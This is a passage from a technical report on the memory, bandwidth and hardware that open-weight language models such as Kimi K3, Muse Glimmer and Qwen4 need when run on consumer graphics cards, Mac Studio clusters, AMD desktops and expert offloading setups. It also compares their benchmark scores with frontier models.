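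A drafting model raised the speed to 233.4 tokens per second in Meta's test, 3.1 times the speed without one, but only to 71.8 in AtomicChat's, or 1.8 times. Part of the difference comes from the size of the drafting model, which the card also has to read. Meta compressed its model to 1.6 GB, while AtomicChat used a 5.1 GB version at 16 bits. AtomicChat reports that Glimmer accepted 17.7% of the drafted tokens. With 15 drafted tokens per pass, that is about 3.7 tokens per pass, including the one Glimmer generates itself, so each pass must have taken about twice as long as an ordinary one.

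Even 40 tokens per second is faster than most people read. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task would need 42 minutes at AtomicChat's slower speed and seven minutes at Meta's fastest, not counting the time to process prompts and run tools.

### Qwen, Gemma and other models of this size

Alibaba, Google and the American company Thinking Machines Lab also release models of this size. The firm Artificial Analysis tests many of them itself and combines the results into an index. In December 2026, the Chinese technology news site 智东西 reported index scores of 25 for Alibaba's new Qwen4-35B-A3B and 20 each for Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini (*35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发*). Inkling 2 Mini also scores well above Glimmer and Gemma 4 31B, according to HeadTopics (*Qwen3.8 27Bより高性能なアメリカ製オープンモデル「Inkling 2 Mini」が公開される＆メモリ16GBで実行できる量子化版も登場*).

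| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Weights at about 5 bits | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion, plus 22 billion in extra parts | 3–4 billion | 22 GB, plus 14 GB | 25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | All | 17 GB | 20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion | 17 GB | 20 |
| Muse Glimmer | 29.6 billion | All language weights | 17–20 GB | Well below 20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | All | 19 GB | Well below 20 |

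In Meta's own tests, Glimmer beat Gemma 4 31B on 19 of 22 capability tests and Qwen3.6 27B, an older version of Alibaba's model, on 12 of 22. Glimmer was better than Qwen at calling tools and searching for information, but worse at operating a desktop and working in a command line. However, Raschka found Glimmer slightly behind Qwen3.6 on the independent index. The index is the better guide to the overall ranking because developers choose which of their own tests to publish.

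At 4 bits, all of Qwen4-35B-A3B would take about 36 GB, slightly too much for a 32 GB card. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 57 billion stored parameters, although the model's name suggests 35 billion. Local Model Watch's *Qwen4-35B-A3BマルチモーダルMoEモデル公開、GGUFやvLLMに対応* (2026) attributes the difference to a table of about 20 billion parameters that stores entries for short sequences of tokens, and another 2 billion parameters that draft tokens ahead. The program running the model only looks up entries in the large table, as it does in an ordinary vocabulary table, so it should be able to keep the table in system RAM without losing much speed. The main model then takes up 22 GB on the card. The 18 GB figure in 智东西's headline probably excludes the table or is based on fewer bits per weight.

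Mixtures of experts are attractive on a single card because they read few weights per token. Qwen4's 3 to 4 billion active parameters take about 2 GB, which would allow 700 to 950 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 if bandwidth were the only limit. Real speeds will be much lower because of small delays between layers, which also slow K3 on fast servers. Stewart estimates "100+" tokens per second for an earlier Qwen model of the same design on a 24 GB card, more than twice the guide's estimate for the dense 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090.

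### Fitting a 27-billion-parameter model on a 12 GB card

The start-up PrismML takes compression further with its Bonsai models, which are versions of Qwen3.8-27B that limit each weight to three values. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested Bonsai 2, a 7.2 GB file that averages 2.1 bits per weight, on an RTX 3090. Bonsai 2 ran 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version. Because its file is less than half the size, it would run about 2.4 times as fast if memory bandwidth were the only limit. Expanding the weights before each multiplication may account for some of the difference.

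On Bartlett's own test of sorting requests into categories, Bonsai 2 got 12 of 47 right, compared with 19 for the 4-bit version. With so few items, the difference could be chance, but Bartlett found that all the additional errors were in the same field and in the same direction, which looks more like a consistent fault.

PrismML released Bonsai 2.5, a 5.9 GB model, in November. HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される* describes better scores on agent tests and a demonstration in which the model fixed a software bug with 180 tool calls and no internet connection. The demonstration shows that a model this small can sometimes finish a long task, but a single example can't establish how often.

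### How they compare with frontier models

The best single-card model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, scored close to some models that need far more memory or run only on a company's servers. It got 25 points, compared with 26 for Mistral Large 4 and 28 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, according to 智东西. Neither of those is among the strongest frontier models, so these scores don't show how far Qwen4 is from the top. Index scores from different years can't show this either, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests. For example, Epoch AI published a score of 53 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from July 2025, but a much newer model of similar size is very unlikely to be only half as capable.

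K3 can be compared more directly on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions. Glimmer scored 83.5% and Gemma 4 31B scored 85.7%, while K3 averaged 93.0% in PatronusAI's repeated runs, described earlier. The setups may differ, but the gap is large enough that Glimmer probably gives about twice as many wrong answers as K3. Meta also tested all four models below on six sets of questions about biology, chemistry and laboratory work.

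| Model | Average of the six | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 70.3% | 48.0% | 89.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.1% | 43.5% | 85.9% |
| Muse Glimmer | 62.1% | 37.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 59.5% | 33.7% | 84.8% |

K3 scored highest on every set, but Glimmer's deficit ranged from 2 to 17 points. An average gap of 5 to 11 points is small for models with about a hundredth of K3's parameters. When Epoch AI estimated that single-card models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, it cautioned that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks. The gap in everyday use may therefore be larger.

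The gap in factual recall should be much wider, because facts take up storage. At 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model can hold roughly 7.5 to 15 GB of facts, compared with 0.7 to 1.4 TB for K3. Bojie Li's fit to open models predicts that a typical 30-billion-parameter model would score about 47% on his test of obscure facts, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Better training can improve a small model's reasoning, but it can't add much storage. A model with a search tool can look up many of the facts it lacks, but only online and only if it searches for the right things.

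Long agent tasks are harder to compare because developers of small models mostly publish comparisons with other small models. Glimmer scored 65.9% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer, and Qwen3.6 27B scored 75.6%. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2, its top model that month, scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1. The test versions differ, so the gap of 14 to 23 points is only a rough indication. In programming, Glimmer solved 51.2% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and Inkling 2 Mini solved 48.2% of those in DeepSWE, a different test. Single-card models can clearly do some multi-step work, but it is much less certain how often they would complete tasks that take a frontier model hours.

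### How far K3 is from fitting

Kimi K3's weights take up 1,560 GB, so they would need:

**1,560 ÷ 32 ≈ 49 cards**

Compression can't make K3 fit on one card. To fit into the 27 GB available, it would have to average 0.08 bits per weight. Even at 1 bit per weight, it would take up 348 GB and need 11 cards. Unsloth's smallest version, at 594 GB, would need 19. A closed model with 1 trillion parameters, the low end of the range estimated earlier, would need 18 cards in K3's format, and one with 10 trillion would need about 175. These card counts don't include memory for the cache or software.

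Using several cards together works well on a small scale. Stewart describes two RTX 3090s that hold a 70-billion-parameter model in a 42.5 GB file. Running K3 on 49 RTX 5090s would be difficult because of their links, slots and power supply, despite the attractive price and bandwidth. The cards would cost about $98,000 at list price, and their combined bandwidth of 88 TB per second is higher than the 64 TB per second of eight B300s.

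NVIDIA has not put NVLink on consumer cards since the RTX 3090. Newer cards exchange data through their PCI Express slots at up to about 64 GB per second in each direction, a fourteenth of a B300's NVLink speed. Splitting every layer across the cards requires frequent exchanges. K3's dimensions also limit this split to at most 32 equal slices, and 32 cards together have only about 1,024 GB of memory, which is too little for the model.

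Giving each card complete layers would need far less communication, but each of K3's expert layers takes up about 17 GB, so a 32 GB card can hold only one. The operator would need about 93 cards, most of them nearly half empty, and only one card at a time could work on a given token. Reading the 137 GB needed for each token at the speed of a single card takes 76 milliseconds, so one user would get at most 13 tokens per second.

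A more practical arrangement would combine the two methods, with 64 cards in eight groups of eight. Each group would hold 11 or 12 layers and split each layer across its cards, using about 25 GB per card. This could be much faster for one user, but the exchanges between cards alone would take at least 0.6 seconds for an 8,192-token chunk of a prompt, compared with 42 milliseconds over NVLink.

Each group would also need a server with eight full-speed slots. An ordinary desktop processor has enough connections for one card at full speed, or two at half speed, and an RTX 5090 is at least two slots thick. NVIDIA rates the card at 575 W, so 64 of them could draw 37 kW, about two and a half times as much as a server with eight B300s. A standard 15-amp household circuit in the United States supplies at most 1.8 kW, enough for two cards and the rest of the computer. The cards would draw less than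 their rated power while waiting for one another, but the operator would still need wiring and cooling that few homes or offices have.

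## Workstations, desktop clusters and running from slower memory

In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, a frontier-scale, open-weight mixture of experts with 816 billion total and 42 billion active parameters. It runs on two Mac Studios that together cost about $44,600. Slower memory allows cheaper setups. One hobbyist ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 at about four tokens per second on a workstation with a single 12 GB graphics card.

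### What each machine can hold

The table covers the main machines between a gaming card and a server. The last column assumes 5 bits per weight, as for the consumer cards, and leaves 10% of the memory for software and a small cache.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 card | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | About $8,500 in 2025, without a PC | 140 billion |
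| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 desktop | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | About $2,000 in 2025 | 180 billion |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark and its copies | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | $4,699 to $10,000 | 180 billion |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | From $2,499 with 36 GB | 180 billion |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB | 1,200 GB/s | $9,500 to $12,300 | 370 billion |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | From $22,299 | 740 billion |
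| NVIDIA DGX Station | 252 GB fast, 496 GB slower | 7,100 and 396 GB/s | About $80,000 | 1.1 trillion |

A memory shortage is changing prices quickly, so the 2025 figures are probably too low by now. The $10,000 in the DGX Spark row is for Dell's version with a 4 TB drive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio*. The same review puts the 256 GB Mac it tested at about $12,300.

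The DGX Station has a data-centre GPU, but only a third of the machine's memory is fast. A model with more than about 360 billion parameters has to keep some of its weights in the slower memory, which has about one-eighteenth of the bandwidth.

Large dense models fit on these machines but run slowly. In Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), the dense Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion parameters at 8 bits, took up 158 GB with a 65,536-token text. That leaves most of a 512 GB Mac free, but the machine must read 128 GB for every token, so it can't exceed 9.4 tokens per second. Muse Spark Open has six times as many parameters but uses only a third as many per token.

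### Muse Spark Open on Mac Studios

At 8 bits per weight, Muse Spark Open takes up 816 GB, which leaves about 200 GB on two 512 GB Macs for the system and the cache. Each token requires reading 42 GB:

**1,200 GB per second ÷ 42 GB ≈ 29 tokens per second**

This is the ceiling if each Mac holds half the layers and the two work in turn. If they split every layer, they can read at the same time, and the ceiling is about 57.

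Apple published measurements for a 4-bit version instead. The model takes up about 493 GB in the NVFP4 format, which Apple says is slightly too much for one Mac once the working data is added. Splitting every layer across four Macs produced 36.73 tokens per second with an 8,192-token context, according to KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026).

The upper limit for that test depends on which weights Apple left at higher precision. The file is larger than the 459 GB that pure NVFP4 would take, so it must contain some weights at higher precision. If those are 16-bit, there are about 24 billion of them, and they may be in the layers that every token uses, as in K3.

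| Where the larger weights are | Read per token | Ceiling on four Macs | Reading time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the model | 25 GB | 189 tokens/s | 5 ms |
| In the layers that every token uses | 58 GB | 83 tokens/s | 12 ms |

In the second case, the "4-bit" model would read more data per token than a version with 8 bits throughout. Either way, each token took 27 milliseconds in Apple's test, so 15 to 22 milliseconds went to something other than reading weights. Most of that was probably spent passing data between the Macs and waiting for each step to start.

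Apple has reduced the exchange delays with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which copies data from one machine's memory to another's with little involvement from the operating system. Apple has supported it over Thunderbolt 5 since macOS 26.2. Geerling reports in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* that RDMA cut the delay from 300 microseconds to under 50 on an earlier generation of Macs. A model with 80 layers needs about 160 exchanges per token when the machines split every layer. At 300 microseconds each, these would take 48 milliseconds and limit the cluster to about 20 tokens per second, however fast its memory was. At 50 microseconds each, they would take 8 milliseconds.

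If two Macs lose as much time to delays as four, they should generate about 25 to 31 tokens per second, at either 4 or 8 bits. KMUG describes the improvement from two Macs to four as large, which fits the lower end of this estimate better. Digital Trends reports that Meta has also shown the two-Mac setup fixing bugs in an app and editing video. These demonstrations are evidence that the model can do multi-step work on such machines, but they don't show how fast or how reliably it does so.

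### Prices and delivery

Apple opened orders for the 512 GB Mac Studio on October 28, two weeks after it published its test. The cheapest version costs $22,299, or $44,598 for a pair. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026) gives late November to early December for delivery, Appleosophy's *Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM now available; starts at $22,299* (2026) gives seven to eight weeks, and Tom's Hardware reports 13 to 15 weeks, which would mean early 2027. Few people outside Apple and Meta can therefore have tested Muse Spark Open on two of these machines by the end of 2026.

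Four 256 GB Macs may be a better purchase than two 512 GB Macs, since they have the same total memory and twice the combined bandwidth. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) puts the price of the four at roughly $38,000, presumably with the cheaper of the two M5 Ultra chips. *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price* (Pandey, 2026) finds that two 256 GB machines cost less than one with 512 GB.

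An ordinary household circuit can supply four of these machines. Apple measured a peak of about 300 W per machine, so together they draw at most about 1.2 kW.

Four 512 GB Macs, costing about $89,200 in total, could hold K3 in the format that Moonshot released, with nearly 500 GB to spare. They would have to read 137 GB from memory for each token, which would limit them to about 9 tokens per second if they worked in turn and 35 if they split every layer. Delays between machines would lower the second figure considerably. Two of these Macs can hold only heavily compressed versions of K3, such as Unsloth's 861 GB file.

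### AMD's four-machine cluster

Kimi K2.5 runs on much cheaper hardware if the user accepts stronger compression. AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) describes a cluster of four Framework Desktop computers with 128 GB of memory each, connected by ordinary 5-gigabit Ethernet. The model file averages just under 3 bits per weight and takes up 375 GB.

By default, the graphics processor in each machine can use 96 GB of the shared memory, or 384 GB across the cluster, which would leave almost nothing for the cache. AMD changed a Linux setting to raise the limit to 120 GB per machine. One machine then runs llama.cpp and uses the other three as extra graphics cards, with some of the model's layers on each.

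The cluster wrote 9.45 tokens per second at the start of a text and 8.30 after 8,192 tokens. K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token, of which about 21 billion are in routed experts and 11 billion in layers that process every token. If the file stores the experts at just under 3 bits and the other layers at 8, each token requires reading about 19 GB. The machines work in turn, so only one machine's bandwidth counts:

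**256 GB per second ÷ 19 GB ≈ 13 tokens per second**

The measured speed is about 70% of this ceiling. The network does not limit the speed, because each machine passes on only a few tens of kilobytes per token, which takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. Adding machines to such a cluster would make room for a larger model, but it would not make K2.5 faster.

Software affected speed more than the network did. Without Flash Attention, a method that avoids writing large intermediate tables to memory, the speed after 8,192 tokens fell to 3.46 tokens per second.

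### Offloading experts to system memory

A single PC can run a mixture of experts that is much larger than its graphics card's memory. The usual method is a form of offloading:

1. The program copies the layers that every token uses to the card and leaves the routed experts in the computer's ordinary memory.
2. For each layer, the card runs attention and the router.
3. The program either copies the selected experts to the card or has the CPU run them where they are.
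4. The card combines the results and continues with the next layer.

Keeping the experts in system memory and the other layers on a graphics card works because a small share of the parameters accounts for much of the data read for each token. In K2.5, the layers that every token uses make up about 1% of the stored parameters but a third of the active ones. In K3, these layers take up 114 GB, too much for a 96 GB card, but AMD's version shrinks them to about 60 GB. A workstation with one 96 GB card could therefore run K3 if it also had about 1.5 TB of system memory for the experts.

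For one user, running the experts on the CPU is usually faster than copying them to the graphics card. At 4.5 bits per weight, the experts K2.5 uses for one token take up 12 GB. Copying them over a PCIe 4.0 connection, which carries up to 32 GB per second, takes 0.37 seconds and limits the speed to 2.7 tokens per second. A CPU with a memory bandwidth of 128 GB per second can read them in 0.09 seconds, and the card sends it only the token's activation vector, about 14 KB per layer.

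### A trillion parameters on a 12 GB card

The hobbyist APFrisco used this method with Optane, a discontinued Intel memory that is slower than ordinary memory (DRAM) but much faster than a drive. Tom's Hardware's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks* lists the machine's parts as an older Xeon processor, six 128 GB Optane modules, 192 GB of DRAM that caches the Optane, and an RTX 3060 card with 12 GB of memory.

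According to the article, the card holds the model's "routing components". The routers alone would take well under 1 GB, so the card probably also holds attention and other layers that every token uses.

The speed of about 4 tokens per second agrees with the bandwidth. Six channels of DRAM of this type can read 128 GB per second, and Tom's Hardware describes Optane as two or three times slower, which would be 43 to 64 GB per second. If the model is a 4-bit version, reading its experts takes:

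**12 GB ÷ 43 to 64 GB per second ≈ 0.19 to 0.28 seconds per token**

Adding 0.02 or 0.03 seconds for the card's share of the work gives 3 to 5 tokens per second. The DRAM cache can hold about a third of the experts, which should raise the speed, but software delays reduce it.

### Running K3 from disk

A program can run K3 with little memory if it reads each part from disk, uses it and discards it. A typical layer needs about 1.2 GB of weights that every token uses and 0.3 GB of selected experts. The largest table, for the output vocabulary, takes 2.3 GB. A computer with 8 GB of memory is therefore enough in principle, and someone has reportedly run K3 on one, taking more than 30 seconds per token.

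That claim is second-hand, but the arithmetic makes it believable. Almost none of the 137 GB that K3 needs for a token can stay in 8 GB of memory, so the drive has to supply it again each time:

**137 GB ÷ 5 GB per second ≈ 27 seconds per token**

A slightly slower drive, at 4.5 GB per second, would take 30 seconds. A 500-token answer would then take more than four hours.

Increasing memory to 128 GB would help a lot, because the computer could then keep nearly everything that every token uses in memory and read only the 26 GB of selected experts from the drive, which takes about 5 seconds. Beyond that, speed improves slowly, because each additional 100 GB holds only about 7% of the experts.

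### Predicting and caching experts

Researchers have tried to reduce these delays by predicting which experts the model will need. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (Lv, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes Apex, which keeps all experts in system memory and a changing selection on the card. Apex predicts the next layer's experts by running that layer's router early, on the current layer's intermediate result, so it can start copying those experts before the card needs them. Neighbouring layers produce similar results, and the paper cites earlier work in which such predictions were right more than 80% of the time.

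Predicting which experts will be needed doesn't by itself hide the time it takes to copy them. For one request to a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, copying the missing experts took 3.8 milliseconds per layer, while the card's computation took 0.7. Apex therefore copies only some of the missing experts to the card and has the CPU run the others. An expert takes the same time to copy whether one token needs it or 20, so Apex copies the ones needed by the most tokens.

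In a preliminary test with 16 requests, leaving all missing experts to the CPU took 3.28 milliseconds per layer. Copying the four busiest experts reduced this to 2.66 milliseconds, but copying 12 raised it to 4.22 because the connection became the bottleneck. Apex estimates the best number to copy for each layer as it runs.

Compared with the best of three earlier methods, Apex processed prompts 31% faster on average and 52% faster at most. It generated text 31% faster on average and 40% faster at most. Lv and colleagues rebuilt the earlier methods in their own software, which makes the comparison fairer, but the original programs might be faster than these versions. The largest model they tested has 106 billion parameters, about a tenth of K2.5's size. Similar gains would raise the Optane machine's speed from about 4 tokens per second to between 5 and 6.

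Poperszky instead changed the model so that a layer's expert results join the calculation a little later than usual, which lets the program read experts from disk while it computes other things. This made a server with a fast drive up to 1.68 times as fast, but a desktop with a slower drive gained nothing overall. Overlapping two tasks can at most halve the total time, and only if both take equally long. K3 would gain little on an 8 GB computer, where it spends nearly all its time reading from disk. Existing models would also need retraining to work this way.

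### Long prompts

Desktop machines fall furthest behind servers on long prompts. On the AMD cluster, the wait for the first token grew faster than the prompt:

| Prompt | Wait for the first token |
|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 40 seconds |
| 8,192 tokens | 91 seconds |
| 16,384 tokens | 239 seconds |

Processing a 100,000-token prompt would take 24 minutes at the speed measured in the longest test, and longer in practice because the speed falls as prompts grow.

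Apple measured the M5 Ultra at up to 4.6 times the M3 Ultra's speed in prefill but only 1.6 times in decode, because the new chip's arithmetic speed rose much more than its bandwidth. Willison cites 26 × 10¹² FLOP per second for the M3 Ultra, and Apple claims in its press release that the M5 Ultra reaches up to 4.3 times as much, or about 112 × 10¹². At that rate, two of the new Macs would need at least 38 seconds to apply Muse Spark Open's weights to 100,000 tokens.

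Real waits can be many times longer. Tom's Hardware ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compressed to 2 bits, on a 256 GB Mac, and the longest prompts took 10 to 25 minutes. Two linked DGX Spark-type machines took less than five minutes with software tuned for them. Much of that gap comes from the software, since a better program brought the Mac's waits close to the pair's when running another model, GLM 5.3 Flash. The program also tripled the Mac's speed at generating text.

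Another approach splits each request between two machines with different strengths. The DGX Spark has about four times the M3 Ultra's arithmetic speed and a third of its memory bandwidth. EXO Labs' *NVIDIA DGX Spark™ + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* therefore proposes processing the prompt on the Spark and writing the answer on the Mac. The Spark sends the cache over a network cable while it is still processing the prompt. This is less worthwhile with an M5 Ultra, which has about the same arithmetic speed as a Spark.

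Long prompts are slow to process with offloading because a few hundred tokens together use nearly every expert. K3 running from a 5 GB per second drive would have to read all 1,560 GB before writing the first word, which would take more than five minutes. If the memory is too small to process the whole prompt at once, the program has to repeat the read for each chunk. Prefix caching avoids reprocessing earlier turns, so long conversations are more practical than new documents.

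### Several users at once

A desktop can serve a few people well if the model is small and dense. Classmethod's *I tried running Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B on DGX Spark* measured 11.7 tokens per second for one request and 88.6 in total for eight simultaneous requests, or about 11.1 each.

Frontier-scale models gain much less because different users need different experts. If K2.5's router chose experts at random, eight users would need 15.5% of the experts in a layer, compared with 2.1% for one user. The Optane machine would read about seven times as much expert data per pass to produce eight tokens, so its total output would hardly rise and each user would get less than one token per second.

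Tests by Lv and colleagues show the same problem on a better-equipped machine, with a 48 GB card and 512 GB of system memory. With 16 simultaneous requests to the 106-billion-parameter model, Apex generated 14 tokens per second in total, or 0.9 per request. It processed prompts at only 38 tokens per second.

One patient user can still get a lot done on such machines because they can run day and night. The following times are for writing 100,000 tokens, as an agent might during a long task. They exclude prompt processing and assume a constant speed.

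| Setup | Speed | Time for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open at 4 bits, four Macs | 36.7 tokens/s | 45 minutes |
| Kimi K2.5 at about 3 bits, four AMD desktops | 8.3 tokens/s | 3.3 hours |
| Kimi K2.5, Optane and a 12 GB card | About 4 tokens/s | 7 hours |
| Kimi K3 from disk, 8 GB of memory | 30 seconds per token | 35 days |

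## How the requirement has changed since 2023

In July 2023, the weights of the leading open model, Llama 2 70B, took up 140 GB. Three years later, the weights of Kimi K3 take up 1,560 GB. Yet the hardware needed to match GPT-4 on general benchmarks has shrunk from several servers to one graphics card, as developers have learned to get the same performance from fewer parameters.

### The largest open models

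The table lists leading open models at the precision in which their developers released them. The server column gives the smallest eight-GPU NVIDIA server with enough memory for the weights. The last column shows how many of NVIDIA's largest GPUs of the time would be needed to hold the weights.

| Model | Parameters | Weights | Smallest eight-GPU server | Largest GPU at the time | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
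| Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | 70 billion | 140 GB at 16 bits | H100 | 80 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 810 GB at 16 bits | H200 | 141 GB | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 671 GB at 8 bits | H200 | 141 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 1,090 GB at 8 bits | B200 | 192 GB | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | About 900 GB, mostly 4-bit | H200 | 288 GB | 4 |
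| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.78 trillion | 1,560 GB, mostly 4-bit | B300 | 288 GB | 6 |

The size of DeepSeek V4 Pro is an estimate that assumes it has the same average as K3, 4.49 bits per weight. Two of the models almost fit on an older server. DeepSeek-V3 is 31 GB too large for eight H100s, and Kimi K2 would leave only 38 GB free on eight H200s, too little for the cache and software. Meta also released an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B, which fits on eight H100s.

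K3 is a fair choice for the last row. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 reports that it ranked third among all models on the Artificial Analysis index just after its release, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

From Llama 2 70B to K3, the weights grew by a factor of 11, or 2.2 per year. Memory per GPU grew by a factor of only 3.6, or 1.5 per year, but the whole shortfall arose in the first year. Since July 2024, the weights have grown by a factor of 1.9 and GPU memory by a factor of 2.0, and four to six of the newest GPUs have been enough to hold each new model's weights. Developers probably choose model sizes with their users' servers in mind.

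Hardware kept up with model size after 2024 only because developers also stored each weight in fewer bits. Parameter counts rose 40-fold in three years, and at 16 bits K3 would need 20 B300s. Developers can't repeat this saving, because going below 4 bits saves much less memory and reduces accuracy more. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU also has 288 GB of memory, the same as the B300 before it. If open models keep growing at the same rate, they will soon need more than one eight-GPU server.

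The amount of data read per token has hardly changed. Llama 2 70B is a dense model, so a server has to read all 140 GB of its weights to produce one token for one user. For K3, the server reads 137 GB per token, because the model uses only a few of its experts at a time. Memory bandwidth has more than doubled, which raises the theoretical maximum speed for one user from about 190 tokens per second for Llama 2 on eight H100s to 470 for K3 on eight B300s. Memory capacity has therefore been a tighter constraint than bandwidth for running the largest open models.

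### Closed models shrank, then probably grew again

For closed models, Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and GPT-4, released less than three years later, at 1.8 trillion. The GPT-4 figure, discussed earlier, is unconfirmed. If it is right, GPT-4's weights took up 3.6 TB at 16 bits, more than twice the memory K3's take up now. Part of the growth in open models was therefore catching up with a size that OpenAI had probably reached by March 2023.

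The next closed models were smaller. The earlier estimate for GPT-4o was about 200 billion parameters, and Erdil put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion. He thinks the main reason was the sudden demand that followed ChatGPT. When a company expects to run a model for millions of people, it can save money by training a smaller model for longer. Llama 3 70B, for example, is the same size as Llama 2 70B, but Meta used about ten times as much computation to train it.

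Other changes also favored smaller models. Research published in 2022 had shown that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Companies also learned to train small models on the outputs of large ones, which is called distillation. Fast, cheap tokens became more valuable as models began to reason at length before answering and developers used more model-written text for training.

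Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, since some of these changes could happen only once and a larger model usually makes better use of a large computing budget. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over three years. The range of 1 to 10 trillion parameters for the largest closed models of 2026 fits both forecasts but is too wide to confirm either.

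### What GPT-4's level of performance needs

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score that can be used to compare models from different years. The scores and release dates below come from Epoch AI. The hardware column lists only what is needed to hold the weights. The GPT-4 entry is based on 8- to 16-bit weights and servers with eight 80 GB GPUs each.

| Model | Index score | Parameters | Weights | Hardware |
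|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.0 | 1.8 trillion, unconfirmed | 1,800–3,600 GB | Three to six servers |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 129.1 | 405 billion | 405 GB at 8 bits | One server |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 127.5 | 70 billion | About 43 GB at 4 bits | Two 24 GB graphics cards |
| Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | 131.1 | 27 billion | About 17 GB at 4 bits | One 24 GB graphics card |

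In two years, the number of parameters needed to match GPT-4 fell by a factor of 67, and the memory for the weights fell by a factor of 100 to 200. The exact date of the match is uncertain because the margins of error of GPT-4 and Gemma 3 overlap. Epoch also gives the June 2023 version of GPT-4 a lower score of 121.8, which Gemma 2 27B had passed by June 2024. The table leaves out the small loss in performance from compressing the open models to 4 bits.

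Single-card models have since scored well above this level. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from February 2026 scores 144.9. However, these scores barely measure factual knowledge, where GPT-4 still has a large advantage.

### How far single-card models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long it takes for models that run on a single consumer graphics card to match frontier performance. It first estimated the largest model that fits. For the 24 GB RTX 4090, Epoch budgeted 14.6 GB for 27 billion parameters at slightly more than 4 bits each, 7.1 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2.1 GB for software. It rounded the limit to 28 billion parameters, and used 40 billion for the 32 GB RTX 5090.

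These limits are close to the 30 to 40 billion parameters derived earlier for large consumer cards. Epoch's cache allowance is now out of date, however, because Qwen3.6 27B needs only about 0.5 GB of cache for a text of that length. A current card can therefore hold either a slightly larger model or a much longer text than Epoch assumed.

Epoch then collected the scores of the best open models within the size limit and of the best models of any size. It fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and measured the average distance between the lines in months.

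| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on one card, scored 74% in July 2025. The first three measures are not independent, because one of them, the index, included the other two at the time.

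Epoch's warning about small models tuned for benchmarks matters for models such as Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 Medium. In April 2024, it scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, against 31% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. That result is weak evidence, since guessing gives 25%. On LM Arena, Phi-3 Medium was 74 points behind GPT-4, which means users would prefer GPT-4's answer about 60% of the time. The longer lag on LM Arena is also consistent with benchmark tuning, although developers can tune models to please voters too. Small models were still catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year while the frontier gained 80.

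On Epoch's newer index, the Qwen model from February 2026 scores 144.9, almost the same as the 145.1 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in March 2025. This is a lag of 11 months, near the upper end of Epoch's range. The estimate is rough because it comes from a single pair of models, and it doesn't show that the lag has grown. Epoch tested the version that Alibaba hosts, and a 4-bit copy on a graphics card would probably score slightly lower.

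In the first five months of 2026, the best open models, regardless of size, trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or six by a stricter definition of catching up. Epoch thinks these figures probably understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't train for.

### Capability per parameter

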